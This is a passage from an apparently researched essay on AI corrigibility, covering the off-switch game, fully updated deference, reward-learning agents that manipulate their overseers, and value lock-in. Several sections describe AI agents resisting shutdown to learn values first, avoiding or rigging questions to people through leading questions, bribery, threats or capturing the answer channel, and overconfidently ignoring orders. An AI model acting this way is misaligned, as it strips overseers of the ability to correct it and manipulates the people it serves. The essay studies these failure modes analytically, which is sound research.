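The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. This holds even if the robot is very confident that its action is good, because this person's refusal can only prevent harm. But the gain depends on the refusal being linked to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting for it would be worth only half as much as acting, so the robot would do better to protect itself.

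If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

gain = σ·φ(μ/σ) − μ·Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. The table uses a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action does harm | Gain from deferring | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
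|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

These gains assume that asking has no drawback. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results need this assumption. Suppose each question takes time worth 0.01 to the person. If the robot's mean estimate of U stays at 1, it stops asking once its standard deviation falls below about 0.58. Starting from a standard deviation of 1, it reaches that point after two noisy readings of U, each with a noise variance of 1. The robot still puts the chance that its action will do harm at 4 percent, but the expected harm is too small to justify another question.

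Stopping at this point is reasonable if the robot's belief is accurate. But a robot might be sure that the values of its proposals have a standard deviation of 0.25 when the true figure is 1. It expects to gain 0.000002 by asking and lose 0.01, so it acts without asking, and 16 percent of its actions do harm. If it asked, the person would refuse about one proposal in six, while the robot expects one refusal in about 32,000. A single refusal would favour the wider distribution by a factor of about 5,000. But the robot is too confident to ask, so it never sees the refusals that would reveal its mistake.

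Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### People who make mistakes or know less

Real people sometimes allow harmful actions and block good ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat a person who errs as someone who sometimes maximises the exact opposite of their own utility. This lets them work out the robot's best action for any belief about U and any pattern of errors. In the simplest pattern, the person errs with the same probability e whatever the stakes. When the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the good cases contribute 1.083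 to the average value of acting and the harmful ones subtract 0.083. Waiting is therefore worth

1.083·(1 − e) − 0.083·e

The value of deferring to the person falls below 1, the value of acting alone, once the person's error rate e exceeds 7.1 percent. The more certain the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be for it to defer. At a standard deviation of 0.25, about two errors in a million are enough to make it act alone.

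People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a person who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 0 the person never errs, and at a very large β they might as well flip a coin. For a bell-curve belief, the gain from deferring is then

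gain = σ²·S − |μ|·C

S is the average rate at which the probability of permission rises with U, so it measures how well the person's choices track what is good for them. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is the loss these interventions would cause if they happened at random.

With this pattern of errors, the gain is positive exactly when β is less than σ²/(2·|μ|). With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.5, and a person at that limit lets through an action worth −1 about 12 percent of the time. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit falls to about 0.03. Ignoring the person can be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

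A robot may also have reason to act alone when it knows something the person doesn't. In an example by Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations of code and computer are equally likely.

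| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission without saying which code it has, the user does best to agree only on the new version, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant can skip the question about the old code because a mistake there lowers the payoff by only 1.

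If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In some of their examples, under the best policy, the assistant defers less after the user learns more, after the assistant learns less, or once the two can exchange limited messages. More deference therefore does not always mean a better arrangement, even when both sides are perfectly rational.

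### A model without the features that matter

A robot can also be wrong about what kinds of things people care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who orders one of ten actions in every round. Each action has ten features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights but sometimes doesn't order the best action. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received and takes the action that looks best under its estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

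A robot that always obeys can't do better than the person giving the orders, but one that has the right list of features and learns their weights can do better by disobeying mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person never errs. As its estimate of the weights improves, a learning robot becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that really are best. An error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot, but has to wait longer because their orders carry less information.

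A robot whose model leaves out features that matter is less obedient than it should be, and it can do worse than one that simply follows orders. In an example adapted from the paper, a booking assistant's model covers only price and speed. One train is slow and expensive, another is average on both, and a third is fast and cheap. A traveller in a wheelchair orders the average train because it is the only one with step-free access. No weighting of price and speed ranks this train above both of the others. If the traveller's earlier orders show a preference for fast, cheap trains, the assistant treats the new order as a mistake and books the fast train.

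Repeating the order doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant's model doesn't include step-free access. After enough repetitions, the assistant might conclude that the traveller cares about neither price nor speed, but it can keep updating its weights correctly forever without finding the reason for the order.

Irrelevant extra features, by contrast, give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeys more often than it would with the right list of features. It still eventually learns the correct weights and does as well as a robot with the right list. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

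They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten rounds in their simulation). For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action then looks best. If the list of features is complete, the action should almost always pass this check. If actions often fail, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

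The test doesn't identify the missing feature, and it relies on the simulated person giving an order in every round, whether or not the robot obeys. A real traveller might stop giving orders to an assistant that ignores them, and the assistant would then lose the evidence that its model is missing something.

### How often to ask

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study how an agent should spread its questions over time. In their *alignment bandit*, an agent chooses among options that each produce one of two outcomes. Option i produces the first outcome with an unknown probability p_i. The person's liking for that outcome is an unknown number w_i between 0 and 1, and their liking for the other outcome is 1 − w_i. The average reward from the option is therefore

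p_i·w_i + (1 − p_i)·(1 − w_i)

The agent sees the outcomes but never the reward. To learn w_i, it has to ask the person, who answers yes with probability w_i. Each question counts as a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward from even the worst option.

One approach is to explore first and then exploit, which means the agent gathers as much information as it can for a fixed number of periods, then always takes the option that looks best. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to training a language model on human feedback and then releasing it. However long the first phase lasts, there is some chance that the agent settles on the wrong option, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time, as the greedy learner's did.

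Asking at a fixed rate has a similar result. If an agent has at least a probability δ of asking a question in every stretch of τ periods, its regret over T periods is at least roughly δ·T/τ. Because this regret grows linearly, the method never becomes ideal, but it can still be a good choice in practice. For example, asking one question every 100 periods adds at least roughly 10,000 in regret over a million periods, or 0.01 per period. That could be worth accepting to avoid a permanent error that adds 0.1 per period.

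An agent using Thompson sampling, a popular method for ordinary bandit problems, never asks questions. As with the Bayesian control rule described earlier, the agent acts as if a randomly drawn hypothesis were true. Because every question carries a penalty of 1, asking is not the best action under any hypothesis. The agent learns how likely each outcome is but not which outcome the person prefers, so it keeps choosing options at random.

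Jeon and Van Roy's alternative, *information-directed sampling*, weighs the cost of an action against what the agent will learn from it. In every period, the agent chooses the mixture of actions that minimises

(expected shortfall)² / expected information gained

The shortfall is the gap between the reward of the best action and the reward the agent expects. Suppose taking the best-looking option has an expected shortfall of 0.2 and teaches the agent nothing, while asking has a shortfall of 1.8. The ratio is then lowest if the agent asks with probability

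0.2 / (1.8 − 0.2) = 0.125

or once in eight periods. When the agent has learned enough to bring the first shortfall down to 0.02, it asks about once in 89 periods. The questions become rarer, but they don't stop as long as the agent expects some shortfall. The robot with a question cost of 0.01, by contrast, stopped asking completely at a threshold.

For this method, Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average loss per period tends to zero. When they tested it on ten random problems with 16 options, regret grew roughly like √T. Agents that explored first, for 3,200 or 16,000 periods, failed to find the best option in a significant number of cases. These simulations are more informative than the theorem about realistic time spans, because with 16 options the proven bound is too loose to be useful until about a billion periods have passed.

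The result also depends on what the agent maximises. Jeon and Van Roy's agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so finding the best option is worth any finite number of questions. An agent that discounts the future can still reach a point where it is right, by its own standards, to stop asking. The expected shortfall is also calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so an overconfident agent would ask too rarely.

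### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their game is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, develops this possibility into a general objection to the idea that uncertainty about its goals would make an advanced AI accept being switched off.

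The case for deference starts from an AI that gives equal probability to three possible versions of what it should value. It rests on these premises:

1. No single outcome is nearly the best under all three versions.
2. People know which version is right, at least in the sense that what they do tends to serve it.
3. If people try to switch the AI off, this is evidence that it is pursuing the wrong version.

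Suppose the AI is acting on the first version when people reach for the switch. It rules that version out and is left with the other two. If it knew which of them was right, it could achieve a result worth 10, but a compromise between them achieves only 5, whichever is right. People are less capable than the AI, but they know what they want and would achieve 7 after a shutdown. Since 7 is more than 5, the AI accepts the shutdown.

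The objection adds one more option, in which the AI avoids being switched off, studies people until it knows which version is right, and then pursues that version itself. Even if the delay reduced the result from 10 to 9, this would still be better than 7. The AI's reason to defer rested on the premise that people's behaviour reflects the right values. If so, the AI can also learn those values by watching people, and an AI that expects to learn them later has a reason to resist being switched off now.

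Making an AI's uncertainty about values impossible to resolve doesn't keep it asking. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right values, the AI has no reason to think that people would serve those values better than it would. And if it expects no further evidence, it can average over the remaining possibilities and act exactly like an AI with one fixed goal, so it no longer gains anything by asking.

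Arbital uses T for the goal the AI would reach after updating on all the evidence it could reasonably get, and V for what people really value. The AI can safely go ahead if T is close to V, but if T is far from V, it resists correction much as if someone had given it the wrong goal from the start. It also has a reason to resist changes to its prior, since a different prior would lead it to a goal other than T.

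Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is sincerely trying to satisfy human preferences and isn't yet sure which colour people like best, so it has a reason to ask about colours. But if its prior gives no weight to the possibility that people dislike paperclips, no answer can change the rest of its plan.

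### Wrong prior or wrong method

Defenders of giving AI uncertain goals reply that people lose little when an AI resists shutdown, provided it reasons well and its prior gives some weight to what people really value. If such an AI concludes that a shutdown would be bad for people, it is probably right. If it is wrong, its prior or its reasoning is at fault, and such faults would cause trouble for almost any approach. On this view, the objection is about wrong priors and commercial pressure to build systems that act effectively rather than ones that judge their own uncertainty well.

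The comparison of 9 with 7 also assumes that people would have to manage without AI after a shutdown. They would more likely repair and restart the system. If they could achieve 9.5 that way, even an AI that expected to learn everything would do better to accept the shutdown.

But people want an off switch precisely because the prior may be wrong. Uncertainty about goals was attractive because it seemed to keep an AI correctable even if its designers had failed to describe human values. If it works only when the prior eventually leads to the right values, the designers still have to get that description right. A very broad prior isn't enough either, as AIXI's dogmatic prior showed. The designers would also have to specify how human behaviour, including people's mistakes, serves as evidence about values.

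Both sides can be right over different periods. While an AI still has much to learn, it may have plenty of reason to ask, and designers could use that time to improve its model of human values. The objection is strongest against relying on uncertainty permanently. An AI may also be correctable for reasons other than uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and the AI in it learns to defer because of the rewards it receives, not because it is unsure what people want.

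The dispute involves two separate complaints. One is that an agent stops asking too early. Asking may be too burdensome, the agent may give too little weight to the future, or its designers may have limited its questions to an initial phase. More questions would help this agent because the answers would change its beliefs. The other complaint is that an agent stops at the right point given its prior, but the prior is wrong. The assistant that knows only about price and speed would gain little from a thousand more orders, and the paperclip AI would only become more certain about the colour.

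The overconfident robot can belong to either case. If its model allows that its proposals may vary more than it thinks, one refusal is enough to correct it. If its model rules this out, the robot will attribute every refusal to bad luck or the person's mistakes. A designer can tell these cases apart by giving the robot a few answers it didn't ask for and checking whether its beliefs change.

### When asking becomes influence

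A third problem arises when an agent can predict how a person's answer will affect its goals. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each possibility a probability of one half, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. A person's answer would settle which is good.

Without asking, the agent causes three deaths, because it values each death at 0.5, so three are worth 1.5, while one cake is worth only 0.5. If it asks, it will make one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent judges those future actions by its current values, which are split between cake and death. Asking is then worth 1 on average, the midpoint of 0.5 for the cake and 1.5 for the deaths. This is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so it prefers not to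 ask. A better designed agent judges each action by the values it will hold after the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5·1 + 0.5·3 = 2, so it asks.

Even this agent avoids the question if it already knows the answer will be "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. Staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, because the agent doesn't count the answer until it hears it, even though it can predict it.

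Armstrong proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later must equal the probability it gives that set now. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must then already value cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. The rule has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, not just on average. Otherwise, the agent could still avoid hearing that the right option is the harder one without changing the overall probabilities of cake and death.

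An agent that does ask can still choose its questions to get the answers it wants. Armstrong mentions asking leading questions, asking people who are tired, and choosing whom to ask. In extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions. The news recommender described earlier influenced its readers without planning to, but this agent has a motive to influence the people it asks.

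*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem by defining two conditions. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goals it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right goals depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives a reward of 1.

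If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It does so even if asking her loses it 1 point under both goals, because 9 points is still more than 1. The child accepts this loss because asking her lets it choose the goal that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple learning agent on a version of this problem in which each step lowers the score by 0.1 and the mother's answer defines the right goal. In one case, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", and for that reason it asked neither. Not asking kept its goals evenly divided, so it went for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the right goal it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

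A learning process that isn't riggable can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent's goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The swap doesn't rig the process, since each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent prefers it because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

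One remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, designers could tell an agent to pursue the goal they would have put in an envelope if they had never switched it on. Replacing the message in the envelope wouldn't change what they would have put there. In the experiments, one agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked. Whenever it already knew her answer, it went straight to the right destination.

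This remedy makes later correction harder. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to define in advance what counts as asking, whose answer matters and how the answer determines the goal. If they get one of these definitions wrong, the agent has no reason to accept a correction.

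## From one agent's error to value lock-in in a society

A traveller whose assistant books the wrong train can complain, switch to another assistant or buy a ticket in person, because the assistant controls so little. A system that ran a country's courts and police, or shaped the opinions of most of its citizens, could remove those options, and a mistake about what people want could then last as long as the system did.

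### What value lock-in means

The EA Forum's reference entry *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life can no longer be altered. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his comparison of the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set into a beautiful or deformed shape.

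In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition available. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published that paper.

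MacAskill still finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody could leave, when a ruler who could change society at any time but never wants to is also a central case. He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future is. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "lock-in" again, and counts a civilisation as locked in once it is heading for a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It assigns lock-in this century at least as high a probability as extinction.

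None of these definitions requires the values to be bad. Model lock-in, by contrast, always involves a mistake.

### Holding a goal in place

Rulers have always died and been succeeded by people with different ideas, which has limited how long one ruler's values could last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, could remove this limit. In Forethought's account of the argument, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that the working systems still have the same goal. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking the ghosts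 of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

The check only detects departures from the stored goal, so it can't detect an error in the goal itself. If the working systems came to recognise that the constitution wronged some group of people, the check would flag that change as a fault.

MacAskill lists several other routes to lasting control. People who no longer age could stay in power indefinitely or design successors who share their values. A believer might also use future technology to become unshakeably certain of a religion, and would then be like the thermostat that has stopped updating.

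Lock-in doesn't require permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a *lock-in escape velocity*, at which a government uses ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more. Whether this leads to permanent control depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, the probability that the government never falls is about 81 percent.

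In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software decays too. Hanson also thinks a single power is unlikely to take over the world. The first objection is weaker against the scheme with stored copies, because a firm cannot restore its founder from a copy. But the scheme assumes that its designers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and recognise that goal later, and both problems are unsolved.

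### A loop between chatbots and their users

Beliefs and values might also become fixed without anyone wanting it. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, people absorb some of what the models tell them, and developers train new models on the result. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

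Their formal model has one language model and N − 1 people, who all want to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps taking noisy readings of it, so nobody stops collecting evidence. The *precision* of a belief is one divided by its variance. In each round, a person combines their own readings with the belief that the language model last reported:

precision of a person's belief = precision of own readings + λ₂ · precision of the model's belief

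The language model does the same with people's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁. A trust weight of 0 means that one side ignores the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means that it counts that belief as much as its own. The estimates are averages weighted by these precisions.

The error lies in treating the language model's belief as independent evidence when it already contains what the person told it earlier. Old evidence thus returns and counts again. Each trip from people to the language model and back multiplies its weight by

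(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this product is at most 1, the group's belief converges to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the belief converges to a false value with probability one. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to bring the product above 1.

Suppose the product is 1.1. One trip takes two rounds, so a reading eventually counts for about 9 percent less than one taken two rounds earlier. Readings from round 101 eventually count for less than 1 percent as much as those from round 1. By round 200, each person is as confident as if the group had taken more than 3 million readings, although its 100 members have taken only 20,000.

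The false belief may still be very close to the truth. With equal trust in both directions, the group's final error in this example is typically about 2 percent of the noise in one person's reading, because the early rounds contain thousands of independent readings. The loop does more harm if people's early mistakes are not independent, for example because everyone starts from the same misleading textbook. Better evidence would normally outweigh the textbook in time, but the loop preserves its influence.

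Having many users doesn't automatically push the product above 1 either. If the language model simply averages what people report, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product reduces to λ₂, so the group goes wrong only if people trust the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

This failure resembles that of the agent that took its own prescriptions as evidence about the patient. Getting people to take more readings wouldn't solve it, because the later readings would still count for less. People and developers would have to keep track of which opinions originally came from the language model.

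Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority knew only what the 100 had said. On all four topics, opinions started far apart and converged near one extreme. On the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

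Some convergence was likely because the simulated people were told to consult the authority and trust it to a set degree, and they received no outside evidence. The same model also played all of them, so its own leanings may have helped determine which extreme they reached. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence, since a belief is locked in only if such evidence fails to change it.

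### What the conversation data show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. They extracted more than 5 million concepts from the data and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. For their main measure of diversity, they pick two concepts at random from people's messages and find the smallest branch that contains both. This branch is typically larger when the messages are more diverse. The measure ranges from 0, if the concepts are all identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

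Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stronger evidence comes from the three dates when the site switched to a new version of one of the models. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo version, however, the direction depended on the measure, and on one measure the trend bent upwards.

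A further test followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for user, language and time. In all six variants, new model versions were associated with lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The agreement among the six adds little evidence because they reuse the same conversations.

These data moderately support the claim that new versions changed what people wrote, but they are much weaker evidence that a feedback loop was responsible. The loop requires the new version to have learned from users' opinions and passed them back, and the study's data cover only the switch and the messages. A new version might also answer in a different style, refuse different requests or suit different tasks, and any of these could narrow what people type. A narrower range of messages also doesn't show that people's beliefs have narrowed, let alone that they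 can't widen again. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occur.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to chatbot versions that differ only in whether they were trained on recent human data. Qiu and colleagues think chatbot companies are best placed to run randomised trials, although outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A year later, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) still described the full loop, in which homogenised human output trains the next systems, as unstudied.

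Other research only partly supports the loop. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites a finding that people produce more ideas, and more elaborate ones, with ChatGPT, but that the ideas are more alike. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

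The chatbot might also mirror each user's opinions, which *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns could create personal echo chambers. Each person's views would then harden while the population stayed as divided as before, so a measure of overall diversity would not show the change.

### Where the comparison with control theory holds and where it strains

In a society, as in control theory, lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. The chatbot's users want only good answers, just as the thermostat leaves its heater off only to save fuel.

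Lock-in can also look like success. MacAskill thinks the people of a future dictatorship may well endorse their leader because someone designed them to. The regime would not need to watch them, and a survey would find sincere, nearly universal approval. The regime's model of its citizens would be as accurate as the predictions of the agent with the loose duct. Like that agent's rule, the model would have helped to produce the evidence that confirmed it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a deliberate form of lock-in, in which decision-makers who expect moral arguments to change their minds arrange never to hear any.

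The comparison is weaker when people's values change in response to the system that serves them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that restricts what its user can do, so that others can rely on the user to cooperate. The AI leads conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if others do, to actually cooperate. But it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of conditional cooperators falls over time until hardly anyone adopts the AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can survive without this decline, although less favourable outcomes remain possible.

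In that model, enforcing a value reduces support for it, which is the reverse of lock-in. It also means the values the designers are aiming for keep changing. A system that updates its estimate of people's values will track changes it helped cause, much like the bank whose interest rates cause some of the defaults it predicts, while one that keeps its original estimate will enforce values that people no longer hold.

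Disagreement between groups is a different problem, and more probing won't resolve it. If half the people in a building want 18 degrees and half want 24, no thermostat setting will satisfy everyone, even if both preferences are known exactly. The groups have to bargain or separate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a separation in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and those who want the greatest total wellbeing get the other galaxies, which would give each side a future close to its ideal.

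### What could make a value mistaken

The thermostat's estimate is wrong if it differs from the heater's true power. Philosophers disagree about whether any similar fact could make a value wrong.

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a society that approved of slavery was wrong in much the same sense as the thermostat. But no instrument measures moral truth, so even a society that tries many ways of life has to judge the results with the values it is testing. Being able to learn the truth might not be enough either. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might prefer not to learn it if moral beliefs always motivate those who hold them to act, or might learn it and carry on as before if they don't.

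Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist. On the simplest anti-realist view, subjectivism, one outcome is better than another for a person if and only if the person prefers it. A basic preference then can't be mistaken, though people can be mistaken about how to satisfy it. Someone who opposes a vaccine because they believe it is harmful may have ordinary values and a false belief about medicine. Experiments can correct factual errors like this whichever theory of morality is right.

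A more refined subjectivism counts a value as mistaken if the person would give it up after ideal reflection. On this view, what people want now can again differ from what they should want by their own standards, and lock-in could stop them from ever correcting the difference. But the standard may differ from person to person. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would have to choose how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to accept and how far to move from their present views. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together are still close after each walks ten metres in any direction, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

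Past moral progress doesn't prove that values tend to improve. People judge history by present-day values, so they naturally see it as moving in the right direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people who held them might see the same history as a decline that their side had stopped.

They also distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to help the poor and believes this is best, but would carry on even after learning that something else was better. Another wants to do whatever is best, and would change course. An institution like the first person is enforcing, even if its goal is kind, because nothing it could learn about morality would change what it does.

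### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are imperfect, a society needs different experiments of living as well as different opinions. He thought people should find out what a way of life is worth by trying it, provided they don't injure others. In control theory terms, this is probing by a whole society. Dissenters help in a similar way when they report harms that the majority has no reason to look for.

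In book passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill similarly calls for cultural and political diversity, free speech so that better ideas can spread, and a *long reflection*, which might take centuries, before humanity does anything irreversible. Variety among institutions also has a statistical benefit. Countries with different laws, like copies of the greedy learner that learn separately, are unlikely to all give up on the better option, as long as they don't copy one another's conclusions.

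Not everyone a society mistreats can dissent. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many past improvements happened because mistreated groups protested and organised for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do this, and future digital minds might not be able to either, if their makers design them never to complain. A society could therefore tolerate every protest and still get no signal about wrongs done to either group.

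Social experiments also differ from a controller's tests in that the people who bear the risks aren't the only ones who benefit. If a town abolishes its police force, every other town learns something useful, but the town's own residents suffer any burglaries. Mill's experiments are mostly voluntary, which limits this unfairness. Even so, the children of a commune didn't choose to join it, and some harms last a lifetime. Voluntary experiments are also likely to be too rare, since most of the benefit goes to people who take no risk.

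That makes imposing them tempting, especially to anyone who counts the benefits to all future generations. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill's overall position makes the needs and views of people now alive "a drop in the bucket" and pays too little attention to conscience. An appeal to the distant future could justify almost any experiment on living people unless those people have rights that the expected benefits can't override.

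### The case for fixing some values

Such rights are themselves values that a society may want to make hard to revise. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity. One reason is that some experiments are too harmful to run even once, and nobody needs to bring back slavery to find out whether it is wrong. Rights such as free speech also protect people who discover and report mistakes, so a society that voted those rights away might lose its means of reversing the vote. MacAskill calls this the *lock-in paradox*: a society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

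Leaving everything open can look reckless to people with any values, so that impression doesn't show that their values are right. MacAskill asks whether a liberal society would want to risk a fascist regime taking over one day, but a fascist could ask the same about liberal democracy. Hanson adds that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could bring about the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

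The reply is strongest against fixing detailed moral content and weaker against fixing rights to speak, leave and vote, which people with very different values can use to argue for changes. Even these rights can't be entirely neutral, because someone has to decide who holds them. Most democracies once withheld the vote from women. Courts and legislatures have often adapted old rights by reinterpreting their wording. An AGI that checks every interpretation against its original copy would prevent this, so it would fix the interpretation of the rights as well as their text.

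The US Constitution has carried liberal values through more than two centuries, and MacAskill thinks AGI could extend some of them much further. But the Constitution also shows the danger of locking in values, because it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and made that clause immune to amendment until then. Because this protection expired, Congress was able to ban the trade from January 1, 1808.

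## Ways to keep an agent testing and correctable

Engineers can schedule tests for a machine, much as a constitutional clause with an expiry date makes a later generation reconsider the question whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Alternatively, they can let the machine decide when a test is worthwhile. They can also make sure people can step in when the tests have missed something. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and several work worst when the agent is most confident of a false model.

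### Small test signals

The simplest remedy adds noise to the action that looks best:

u = K·x + w

K is the gain that would be best if the current estimates were right, and w is a random test signal. Since w does not depend on the temperature, the action is no longer strictly proportional to the temperature, so the agent can use the readings to distinguish a from b. The test signal prevents invisible errors, but it disturbs the system and uses extra fuel in every period.

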